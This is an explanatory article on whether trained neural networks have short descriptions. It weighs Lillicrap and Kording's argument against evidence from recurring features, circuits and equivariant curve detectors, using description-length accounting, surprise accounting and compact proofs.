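# Recurring features and circuits as evidence that trained neural networks are compressible

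## The claim that a trained network has no short description

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, many billions of them in large models. Engineers write down the general form of a calculation, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers until the program does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out what these numbers do, and researchers disagree about how short the answer could be. Some hold that a trained network has no short description, and that only the procedure that produced it can be described briefly. Others point out that some parts recur many times within one network and appear again in separately trained ones, and argue that each recurring part needs describing only once.

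### What a network consists of

The network's adjustable numbers are called weights. A neuron, the network's basic unit of calculation, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and often replaces a negative result with zero. For inputs x₁ … xₙ, weights w₁ … wₙ and a constant b, such a neuron computes max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. The values a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with each input, so a short description of the activations does not by itself give a short description of the weights.

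Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer contains attention heads as well as ordinary neurons. For each token, an attention head computes how relevant the other available tokens are and carries information over from the relevant ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention heads move and combine information between positions in the text, while the layers of neurons transform it and often retrieve factual knowledge.

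Training starts from random weights. The network runs on examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs fall short of the desired ones. A learning rule then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest such rule repeatedly replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, η is a small step size, and ∇L(θ) records how the loss L responds to each weight. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of the process: the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), the data, the task or objective, and the learning rule. The architecture, objective and learning rule together form the training recipe, while the data are separate and much larger. Anyone with access to the system can record every weight and activation at every step, but according to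 Simon and colleagues, the complex way the ingredients interact makes it hard to develop a theory.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curved edge or a floppy ear. It may be represented by a single neuron or by a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of many neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, count as a feature any unit of representation that can't readily be split into simpler independent factors, whether or not people have a word for it. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for representations of concepts that humans can interpret, and require that changing the feature also change what the network does. Anyone listing a network's parts has to choose a definition, because the two may give different lists.

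A circuit is a set of features or components, and the weights between them, that together carry out one computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced several circuits in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In one, a neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. A motif is an abstract pattern of wiring that recurs in many circuits. For example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then merges the two into neurons that respond to either. The motif here is splitting into cases and then merging them, whatever the cases are.

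Many neurons are harder to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the link between them is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so features that seldom occur together can share neurons with little interference. InceptionV1 appears to do this with cars. It has a pure car detector in one layer, and in the next it spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Bereska and Gavves describe such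 a network as a compressed simulation of a larger and sparser one. This makes a short description harder to find, because unpacking the features lengthens the list of parts before any repetition can shorten it. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give every feature its own.

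### Tic-tac-toe, Go and the tail of rules

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who both work across neuroscience and machine learning, set out the case against short descriptions in 2019. They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training the same network consists of millions of weights, which hold knowledge about many types of object across many kinds of scene. They used four premises to argue from this contrast to a conclusion about understanding.

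The first concerns understanding, which requires an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind and work with. A patient clerk with a calculator and a printout of all the weights could reproduce every output of the network without understanding how it works.

Tasks differ in how far they allow this, and here Lillicrap and Kording compare two board games. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe. Go has general principles too, and they help a beginner, but behind them comes a heavy tail of further rules, each of which matters in only a few positions. A player who stops learning them at any point gives something away to one who went on. (The rules of legal play in Go fit on a page. It is the rules for playing well that run on.)

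The argument then extends from games to networks with human-level competence, which have to store facts about a complicated world. By the last premise, those facts do not compress. Knowing the shape of a giraffe does not help with the shape of a teapot, so a network that recognises both must use weights for both. On this argument, the code that produces a network is easier to understand than the network itself. Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that the same is true of brains, and advised neuroscientists to focus more on development and learning.

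Others reach the same conclusion with shorter arguments. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, remarked in a 2018 interview that if simple rules could settle whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Simon and colleagues invite readers to try writing a function that separates dogs from cats by pixel values, and add that deep learning exists because this is so difficult. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could grasp would ideally take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If such a paragraph existed, it adds, that might mean the model itself could be orders of magnitude more efficient. It concedes that identifying core features compresses a model considerably, but argues that this loses the edge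 cases, which much of the model's complexity is there to handle.

This is a strong argument against a description as short as a paragraph, but a weaker one against longer descriptions that are still much shorter than the network. A description one hundredth the length of a terabyte of weights would fill ten gigabytes, far more than anyone could read, but it would still prove the network compressible. The premise about facts is also narrower than the conclusion, because it covers only what a network stores. The machinery that looks up and combines the facts could be much more regular than the facts themselves, and we can find out how much of a network goes to each only by measuring it.

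### A claim "for the moment"

Lillicrap and Kording put forward their conclusion only "for the moment". They allowed that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language", between the raw weights and the training code, that could describe a trained network compactly. Their test for such a language is whether people could use it to write a capable network directly, without training one.

The test is severe because a compressible network can fail it. Suppose someone devised a scheme that described a network in a tenth of the space, but could fill in the scheme only by first training the network and then translating it. The scheme would fail the test even though it compressed the network. Passing would therefore be good evidence of understanding, but failing leaves open whether a shorter description exists. Olah and colleagues roughly passed the test on a very small scale when they set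 the weights of a curve detector by hand and got a fair imitation of the trained one, but a curve detector is far simpler than a capable network.

A related but stronger claim is that a network can only ever be compressed through its training recipe. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of image networks as models of biological vision, describes a similar position, that the compact way to describe a network is to give its architecture, objective and learning algorithm, from which the specific computations emerge. The review acknowledges that labels such as "face detector" look woefully incomplete as an account of what a network computes. But it suggests that a description beyond the recipe may be possible, because only certain sets of weights perform well on real tasks, and those sets may share essential properties that nobody has yet identified.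 Two findings encouraged this hope. With a training method called the "lottery ticket", researchers can discard most of a network's weights without losing performance, and in another study they could predict up to 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. Both findings show redundancy in the weights, which counts against the claim that the recipe is the only way to compress a network, though knowing which weights are dispensable does not explain what the others compute.

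The recipe is also short partly because it leaves out the training data and the random starting weights, without which it does not specify a particular network. The same hundred lines of code produce a different network when the training photographs change, and the 2020 review calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact". This objection does not apply to a Go program that learns purely by playing against itself, because it generates its own data from the rules of the game, but a program that recognises objects has no such rules from which to generate its data.

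Work on the theory of training doesn't depend on the stronger claim either. Simon and colleagues, who want a mathematical science of how networks learn, see interpretability as complementary to it and compare the two fields to physics and biology. They expect that if large models share mechanisms, the shared behaviour will have a simpler description than any single model does.

### The counterclaim from reused parts

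The case for compressibility through reuse builds on three claims that *Zoom In* calls speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and can be rigorously studied and understood. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can be studied and understood in the same way. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. These claims are not about compression, but together with the motifs they suggest a way to achieve it. Researchers could describe each feature, circuit or wiring pattern once in a catalogue, then describe networks by referring to the entries. Olah and colleagues imagined that, if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers might compile a "periodic table of visual features". In 2020 they considered their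 evidence for universality anecdotal. It consisted of a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, that seemed to form in image networks of several designs.

The counterclaim depends on whether reuse shortens the description and how much of the network the reused parts cover. Copies of a part are seldom exact, so a complete description needs extra bits to record where each copy goes and how it differs from the others. As for coverage, after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had only begun to understand a single vision model. Even in the circuits they understood best, they could not explain the role of many smaller weights. If a catalogue of reused parts accounted perfectly for a tenth of a network's weights and left the rest unchanged, it would shorten the description by at most a tenth.

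## When reuse makes a description shorter

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to state it completely in an agreed language. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input, and it can be far smaller than K(x). For example, a second copy of a book takes almost no bits to describe to someone who already has the first.

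Most strings of bits have no short description, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in a million strings of a given length can be shortened by even 20 bits, so a large saving on a network's weights is very unlikely to be an accident. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove a lower bound on any particular string's complexity, the length of its shortest description. Finzi and colleagues put the usual limit at a few thousand, while the largest AI models contain terabytes of information. So nobody can prove that a large network has no short description, and researchers can only report that they failed to find one. Finding a single shorter description, however, is enough to show that the network is compressible.

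### Catalogue, uses and remainder

The minimum description length principle, a statistical criterion for choosing between models, splits a description into two parts. It adds the bits that state a model H to the bits that state the data x for someone who knows the model:

L(x) = L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

A pattern that repeats in the data can go into the model once. If the data are a network's weights and the patterns are recurring parts, the sum becomes:

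total = catalogue + list of uses + remainder

The catalogue contains each reusable part once, along with any rule for transforming it. The list of uses records where each copy goes and how to rotate or scale it. The remainder corrects any errors left by the other two.

Suppose a network contains ten curve detectors, each at a different angle and with 5,000 weights of 8 bits. Listing every weight takes 10 × 5,000 × 8 = 400,000 bits. If the detectors are exact rotated copies of one template, the template takes 40,000 bits and the ten angles, at 8 bits each, take another 80. The total is about 40,000 bits, leaving aside the rule for rotation, which is short and appears only once. If every weight also needs a 2-bit correction, the corrections add 100,000 bits and the total rises to about 140,000.

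| Remainder per weight | Total for ten detectors | Share of the plain list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 40,080 bits | 10% |
| 2 bits | 140,080 bits | 35% |
| 4 bits | 240,080 bits | 60% |
| 6 bits | 340,080 bits | 85% |
| 8 bits | 440,080 bits | 110% |

The saving disappears when the remainder reaches about 7.2 bits per weight, and beyond that the template makes the description longer. In general, n copies of a part with b bits per weight and a remainder of r bits per weight take up about 1/n + r/b as much space as the plain list. Adding copies shrinks only the 1/n term, so a thousand copies with 8 bits per weight and a remainder of 2 bits per weight still take up more than a quarter of the space of the plain list.

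A remainder of 2 bits is also hard to achieve, because the template has to place each 8-bit weight within a window of four levels out of 256. A template that only narrows each weight down to half its range leaves 7 bits per weight to specify, and it shortens the description of the ten detectors by less than 3%. Detectors can look very similar in a picture even when sharing a template saves few bits.

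The size of the remainder depends on what the description has to reproduce. An exact copy of the weights includes digits that make no difference to the output. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) let the loss rise by a fixed amount and measured how far they could compress a model within that allowance. They compressed Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, by storing the weights less precisely or by replacing large matrices with products of smaller ones. Compressibility closely followed a theoretical estimate of how much information about the data a model's weights hold. A description that uses a template should be compared with the plain list under the same allowance. If a network works equally well with 4-bit weights, the plain list of the ten detectors falls to 200,000 bits, and the template saves space only if its description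 is shorter than that.

### Copies, shared parts and parts common to several networks

The ten detectors are copies inside one network, and this kind of recurrence directly shortens the description of the network's weights. Interpretability researchers also use "recurrence" for one part serving many inputs or tasks, and for the same part forming in separately trained networks. Neither of these has the same effect on the description's length.

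Suppose a part of a network takes 40,000 bits to describe and contributes to ten tasks. Separate descriptions of the ten tasks would use 400,000 bits on that part, while a joint description would include it only once. But the network's list of weights already contains the part only once, so the list gets no shorter. This kind of sharing helps explain a wide range of behaviour with a few mechanisms. It may even be evidence against the weights being compressible, because a network with ten separate copies of the part would be easier to compress.

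Suppose three networks each take 1,000 bits to describe, and all contain the same 200-bit part. Describing them separately takes 3,000 bits. A joint catalogue can describe the shared part once in 200 bits, leaving 800 bits for each network, for a total of 2,600 plus a few bits to mark where the part goes. The catalogue saves nothing for a single network, which still takes 200 + 800 = 1,000 bits. A reader who already has the catalogue needs only 800 more bits, but this is a conditional length, which leaves out the 200 bits in the catalogue.

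Recurrence across networks can be indirect evidence that a single network is compressible. If a part forms from many different random starts, the starting weights do not determine it, so it must come from something the networks share, such as the data or the objective. A rule that derived the part from those shared causes might be shorter than the part itself, but no saving can be counted until someone states the rule.

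### Short for each input, long for the network

Many interpretability methods search for a small set of parts that matter in each forward pass, which is one run of a network on one input. These sets can give a short account of every forward pass without making the description of the whole network any shorter.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits a network's weights into simple pieces, gives an extreme example. Each training input is assigned its own invented piece of weights, which produces the right output for that input and is counted as the only piece that matters there. One more piece, counted as never mattering, makes all the pieces sum to the network's real weights. A single piece then describes each forward pass on the training data, but the full description needs a piece for every training input. It amounts to a lookup table,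 which can be built without looking inside the network and fails on new inputs.

Their remedy is a stricter test, in which any combination of the pieces that supposedly don't matter for an input can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The lookup table fails because keeping some of the pieces for other inputs changes the output. If a decomposition passes, short descriptions of how the network handles different inputs can also be combined, because keeping the pieces needed for two inputs preserves the output for both. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strict the test should be, because an extensive search for combinations that change the output can sometimes exploit random noise in pieces that are effectively idle.

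Even an accurate decomposition may not shorten the description of the whole network. Suppose a network splits into 10,000 pieces and each input uses 100 of them. Specifying which 100 takes about 800 bits, so a reader who already has the catalogue of pieces needs only a short description of each forward pass. But if different inputs use different pieces, the catalogue may be as large as the network. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that they have no principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

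### Few bits and easy reading

A description can also be short and unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, equate structure with compressibility but deny that every compression is an explanation, since a zip file gives no obvious insight into the document it encodes. Conversely, the label "curve detector" is easy to read and takes up only a few bytes, but nobody could rebuild 5,000 weights from it, so the remainder would take up almost all of a complete description.

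Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, combine both concerns in one formula for scoring explanations, where lower is better. Its representation term counts the bits needed to describe the parts and their connections, and its interpretation term measures how hard it is to match the parts to human concepts. Under their parsimony criterion, splitting a network into new parts improves the explanation only if the representation term falls by at least as much as the interpretation term rises. A computer can minimise the representation term, which depends only on the model. Researchers have explored the interpretation term much less, and it varies with the reader.

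Gauderis and colleagues expect the two terms to decrease together in practice, because the regularities that help a network solve a task are often the ones people use to understand it. Their proofs don't assume this conjecture. It is least plausible for the long tail of special cases that Lillicrap and Kording described, where there may be few regularities for either the network or the reader to use.

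### The cost of the training recipe

The same accounting applies to the training recipe, which specifies a particular network only together with the data and the seed (the number that fixes the random starting weights). The three describe the network completely if the arithmetic is exactly reproducible. The code may take a few kilobytes and the seed a few bytes, but a million photographs of 100 kilobytes each take 100 gigabytes. That is a thousand times the size of a network with 25 million four-byte weights, which takes 100 megabytes. The recipe is short only for a reader who already has the data, so its length, too, is conditional.

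Charging for the whole data set is too harsh, however, because a network does not retain everything it trains on. Finzi and colleagues describe a way to separate the two costs. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits each training example in a code based on the network's current predictions, which is shorter the better the network predicts the example, and both then train on it. At the end the receiver has the data and the trained network. Subtracting what the data would have cost under the finished network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

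Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

Here Zᵢ is the example at step i, Pᵢ is the network at that step, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. It is only an estimate because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result may not be an upper bound.

A stricter method trains a student network on examples that a teacher network generates. The number of bits needed to encode each example depends on how far the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, so no bits are spent on randomness in the original data. *Requential Coding* (2026), which introduced the method, reports far smaller compressed sizes for neural networks than earlier work had, an advantage that grows with model size. The code reproduces the student exactly but not the teacher, and the receiver has to repeat the training to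 recover the student.

This is strong evidence that trained networks can be compressible, but it does not depend on features or circuits. It supports Lillicrap and Kording's view that training is the compact way to specify a network, though the message is much longer than a hundred lines of code. A catalogue of parts has to be compared with that message, and its main advantage is that a reader can use the parts without training anything.

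The time it takes to unpack a description matters most for programs that generate their own training data, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and other board games. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so the Kolmogorov complexity of its weights is small even though they fill megabytes. Finzi and colleagues object that this measure assumes unlimited computing power. They propose "epiplexity", which takes the shortest two-part description of the data that runs within a time limit and counts only the bits used to describe the model. If the limit is too short to repeat the training, a description can't rely on the rules and learning algorithm to reproduce the weights and has to state their structure directly.

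### Surprise accounting

An explanation of something a network does can be scored in bits as well, with the network itself taken as given. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out one method. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical explanations of neural networks.) The score is the sum of two terms:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

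The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. They correspond roughly to the catalogue and the remainder.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is one bit of surprise, so the total is 256 bits.

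An observer may first notice that the final gate is an OR. Recording this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, and the total falls to about 107. The observer may next notice that, at each of 15 places, whether the top half has a NOT predicts whether the bottom half does. Recording this takes 15 bits and raises the chance of TRUE only from 75% to about 78%, so the total hardly changes. Finally, the observer may notice that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa, which takes 7 more bits to record. Together, these patterns show that the bottom half is the negation of the top, so one of them is always TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

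The circuit is also an example of reuse, because its bottom half is a transformed copy of its top half. A plain list of the circuit takes 45 bits, one for each choice between AND and OR and one for each place where a NOT could go. With a rule that builds the bottom half from the top, a description needs only 23 bits: 22 for the top half and 1 for the final gate. The example also shows that progress on a partial explanation may be hard to see. Of the top half's 22 bits, the 15 for its NOT gates improve the explanation very little until the other 7 complete the pattern.

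ARC applies the same test to memorised facts. A lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network's behaviour if no other explanation has a lower total. By this standard, a network that has memorised facts can still be explained, but the facts make its shortest explanation long.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured explanations by the length of the proofs they make possible. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. All of them worked in much the same way, attending more to larger numbers and copying the number that received the most attention.

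Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 strategies for proving that a model's accuracy is at least some value. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guarantee, and its tightness by how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy. Running the model on all 17 million or so possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, while proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. An explanation of the model is useful if it leads to a proof that improves on mixtures of these two.

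| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the model's pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the full explanation, best version | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to determine the model's behaviour if the explanation is right. A modest amount of understanding made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next sixteenfold reduction lowered it by another 25 points, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed practically nothing. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that matched the simplified explanation more closely.

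The part of the model that determines where it attends is very nearly a single simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next one. Ignoring the rest does little harm, but it loosens the guarantees. The attention part is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up.

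ARC concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It proposes heuristic explanations instead, which assume that what is left over has no structure unless someone points to some. For the same small transformers, heuristic explanations gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but without a guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, views compact proofs more favourably, as a way to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity regardless of how researchers arrived at it.

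Gross first wanted the proofs, but came to want the measurement they provide. In *40*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2025), he said that interpretability amounts to compressing explanations and that proofs show how much compression a researcher has achieved. This measure counts the time it takes to check a proof, not to find one. He also said that the hardest parts of a network to compress seem to be its non-linearities, the steps where the output is not a weighted sum of the inputs. All of this evidence comes from toy models that lack the layers of neurons found in ordinary transformers, so it supports the method more than it supports any estimate of how compressible a large network is.

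### The choice of language

The most basic objection to all these scores is that the language is arbitrary. A language with one network built in could describe that network in a single bit. ARC's figure of 1 bit for the OR gate likewise assumes that gates are either AND or OR, with equal probability, and a different assumption would change the total.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of an object differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This bound depends on the languages but not on the object. The trick of building the network into the language fails because the translator must then include the network's definition, which adds back the length the trick removed. But the bound can be arbitrarily large, so for a single network of fixed size it could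 exceed the saving in dispute.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, extended this guarantee to transformers. Codes for neural networks usually rest on an arbitrary assumption about which weights are likely. Shaw and colleagues proved that, as transformers grow, some codes for them approach the best possible compression of any data set, up to a constant. They acknowledge that little can be concluded from the guarantee about models of realistic size. On a simple algorithmic task, their measure favoured a compact solution they had built by hand, but ordinary training from random weights did not find it.

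Urdshals and colleagues use the network's architecture to define the description language. In their code, a network's behaviour counts as simple if a large share of all possible weight settings produces nearly the same behaviour, because a rough specification of the weights is then enough to describe it. This removes some of the freedom to choose the language, but it ties the result to one architecture, so the result can't be used to determine which of two architectures has the simpler networks.

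For the evidence from recurring parts, the objection matters most when savings are small. Someone whose language lacks a word for rotation has to define it once, which takes perhaps a few thousand bits. That is far less than the 260,000 bits saved on the ten detectors with a 2-bit remainder, but it would outweigh a saving of 1,000 bits.

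## Curve detectors and repeated templates in vision networks

The curve neurons in InceptionV1 are a real counterpart to the worked example of ten rotated detectors. A team at OpenAI expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them. They are probably the best-understood neurons in the network, and they are an example of a repeated template in weights that were learned rather than designed.

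### What the ten neurons respond to

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grids of weights at every position in an image. Researchers therefore count a detector as one neuron, although the network computes a separate value for it at each position. The ten curve neurons are in a layer called mixed3b, the last of the five layers that the team grouped as early vision. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it, and together the ten cover most orientations.

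Brightness, texture and colour have little effect on a curve detector's response. The response rises slightly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour or when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. The team considered several explanations for the effect of the short lines, including the spokes of wheels and the marks around clock faces, but did not settle on one. The network was trained only to sort photographs into categories, many of them dog breeds, so the detectors presumably formed because they help with that task.

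### From edges to curves

The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one angle within a small patch. The second layer combines Gabor filters of similar angles, including pairs with light and dark swapped, into edge detectors that depend less on the edge's exact position. The third and fourth layers combine these into line detectors and early curve detectors, which also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The line and early curve detectors then combine into the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, which do not respond to opposite-facing curves.

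A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full one. When the two detectors have the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found positive weights along the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector therefore responds when the early one detects matching pieces of curve along its length. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve facing the opposite way lowers the full detector's value. If the orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that better matches the early detector.

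### Testing the label

A neuron that responds to curves might also respond to something else, so the team tested the "curve detector" label in several ways. One was feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a neuron fire more strongly. For the curve neurons it always produced curves, even when the procedure also favoured variety among the images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the test shows that curves cause the neuron to fire. It does not show what causes weak firing, which makes up most of the neuron's activity in ordinary photographs.

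To cover the whole range of activations for a single curve neuron, one researcher sorted over 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. He used four groups: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and curves produced the strongest activations.

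However, strong activations are rare, since the neuron fires in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. The team therefore multiplied each activation level a by its probability P(a) to get that level's contribution to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. The team considered this figure conservative because, when they traced which part of the image had activated the neuron, many patches labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. That explanation is plausible, but whether curves account for any of the remaining 45% depends on it.

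Drawn curves allow more control than photographs. Simple drawings at the right orientation raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, while changes of colour had little effect. Sharp corners activated the neuron less than smooth arcs did, and rounding the corners increased the response. However, barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. A simple geometric template would not reproduce those jumps, so they would be part of the remainder.

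Joint tuning is the most important test for compression. The team took photographs that activated one curve detector and gradually rotated them. As that detector stopped firing, the next one in the family started. This is good evidence that the ten neurons compute rotated versions of one function, which ten images of curves alone would not establish.

### Weights that depend only on relative orientation

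Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this pattern equivariance. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve detectors, x is an image and f(x) is the list of their ten activations. On the left side of the equation, g rotates the image by a tenth of a turn, and on the right side it moves each activation to the next detector. If the equation holds, rotating the image has the same effect on the list as shifting the activations by one place. The real detectors satisfy the equation only approximately.

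The neurons can behave this way because their weights have a matching symmetry. If T rotates a feature into the next member of its family, then for features a and b in successive layers

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Apart from rotation, the weights connecting an early curve detector to a full one depend only on the angle between the two. Ten early and ten full detectors have 10 × 10 = 100 connections, each a grid of 25 weights, for a total of 2,500 weights. Since there are only ten possible angles between an early detector and a full one, ten grids (250 weights) and a rule for rotating them are enough to produce all 100.

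The saving in InceptionV1 must be smaller than this, for two reasons. First, a square grid maps exactly onto itself only under quarter turns, so turning it by 36 degrees requires estimating values between grid points, and the estimates will not match the trained weights exactly. Olah and colleagues illustrated the rule with four detectors a quarter turn apart, which they had selected for their clean weights and even spacing. Second, the network condenses many inputs into a few intermediate values and then applies a grid to those. The team obtained the 5 × 5 grids it displayed by multiplying the weights of these two steps together, ignoring a non-linearity between them. The stored weights are already more compact than the displayed grids, so a template would save less.

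Convolution is an older use of the same idea. Without convolution, a network trained on images learns the same edge filter separately at different positions. A convolutional network stores the filter once and applies it everywhere, which removes what might otherwise be tens of thousands of shifted copies of each feature. A plain list of InceptionV1's weights already includes this saving, so any further saving from rotation and the other transformations must come from the weights that remain.

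### Families of scale, colour and reflection

Olah and colleagues found transformed copies of many other features, and the kind of transformation changes with depth.

| Transformation | Examples | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, lines, edges, boundaries between textures | Mainly early layers |
| Scale | Circle detectors | Usually spread over several layers, with small circles first |
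| Hue | A spot of one colour surrounded by its opposite | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Reflection | Dog snouts, S-curves, a person beside an animal | Mainly middle layers |
| Other | Long and short snouts, human and dog versions of one feature | Various |

Some families combine two transformations. Colour-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and angle. Rotating one by 180 degrees has the same effect as swapping its hues.

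The size of a family limits how much a template can compress it. Ten exact copies can shrink to a tenth of their original length, but a mirrored pair can only shrink to half. Reflection becomes more common than rotation in the middle layers, so templates save less there even if every pair is an exact mirror image.

The high-low frequency detectors are a useful second case because the team had not expected to find them. They respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. *Zoom In* had mentioned them briefly, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b. The strongest inputs to all fifteen come from the same two groups of neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse. Each detector has positive weights from one group on one side and from the other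 group on the opposite side, at its own angle. A description could therefore state the two groups and their arrangement once, then list fifteen angles. One exception is an input neuron that detects contrasts between textures and has a direction of its own, but contributes to a high-low detector as though it detected only fine texture.

Elsewhere in the network, several colour-contrast detectors at different angles feed a neuron that responds to a green spot on purple, whichever way the image is turned. Olah and colleagues point out that the weights form the same pattern as in the high-low detectors, with inputs and outputs exchanged. A catalogue could therefore use one entry for both circuits.

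### Unioning over cases

The mirrored pathways for dog heads follow another motif, which *Zoom In* calls "unioning over cases". The pathways stay separate over three layers and then merge. At the merge, the weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts meet at the same point. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. This confirms that the network uses the pathway, although other connections bypass both pathways and carry information about parts of a dog's head to the final detectors.

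There is tentative evidence that ResNet18, another image network, does something similar with size. Its layers form blocks, and each block adds its input to its output. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for neurons whose input responds to a small version of a feature while the block computes a response to a larger version. Adding the two gives a neuron that responds to both. About 18% of the neurons in each of two blocks met Longon's criteria, which relied on artificial images, but other blocks had far fewer or none. Overwriting these neurons with their average values consistently harmed recognition of enlarged images slightly more than overwriting random neurons did.

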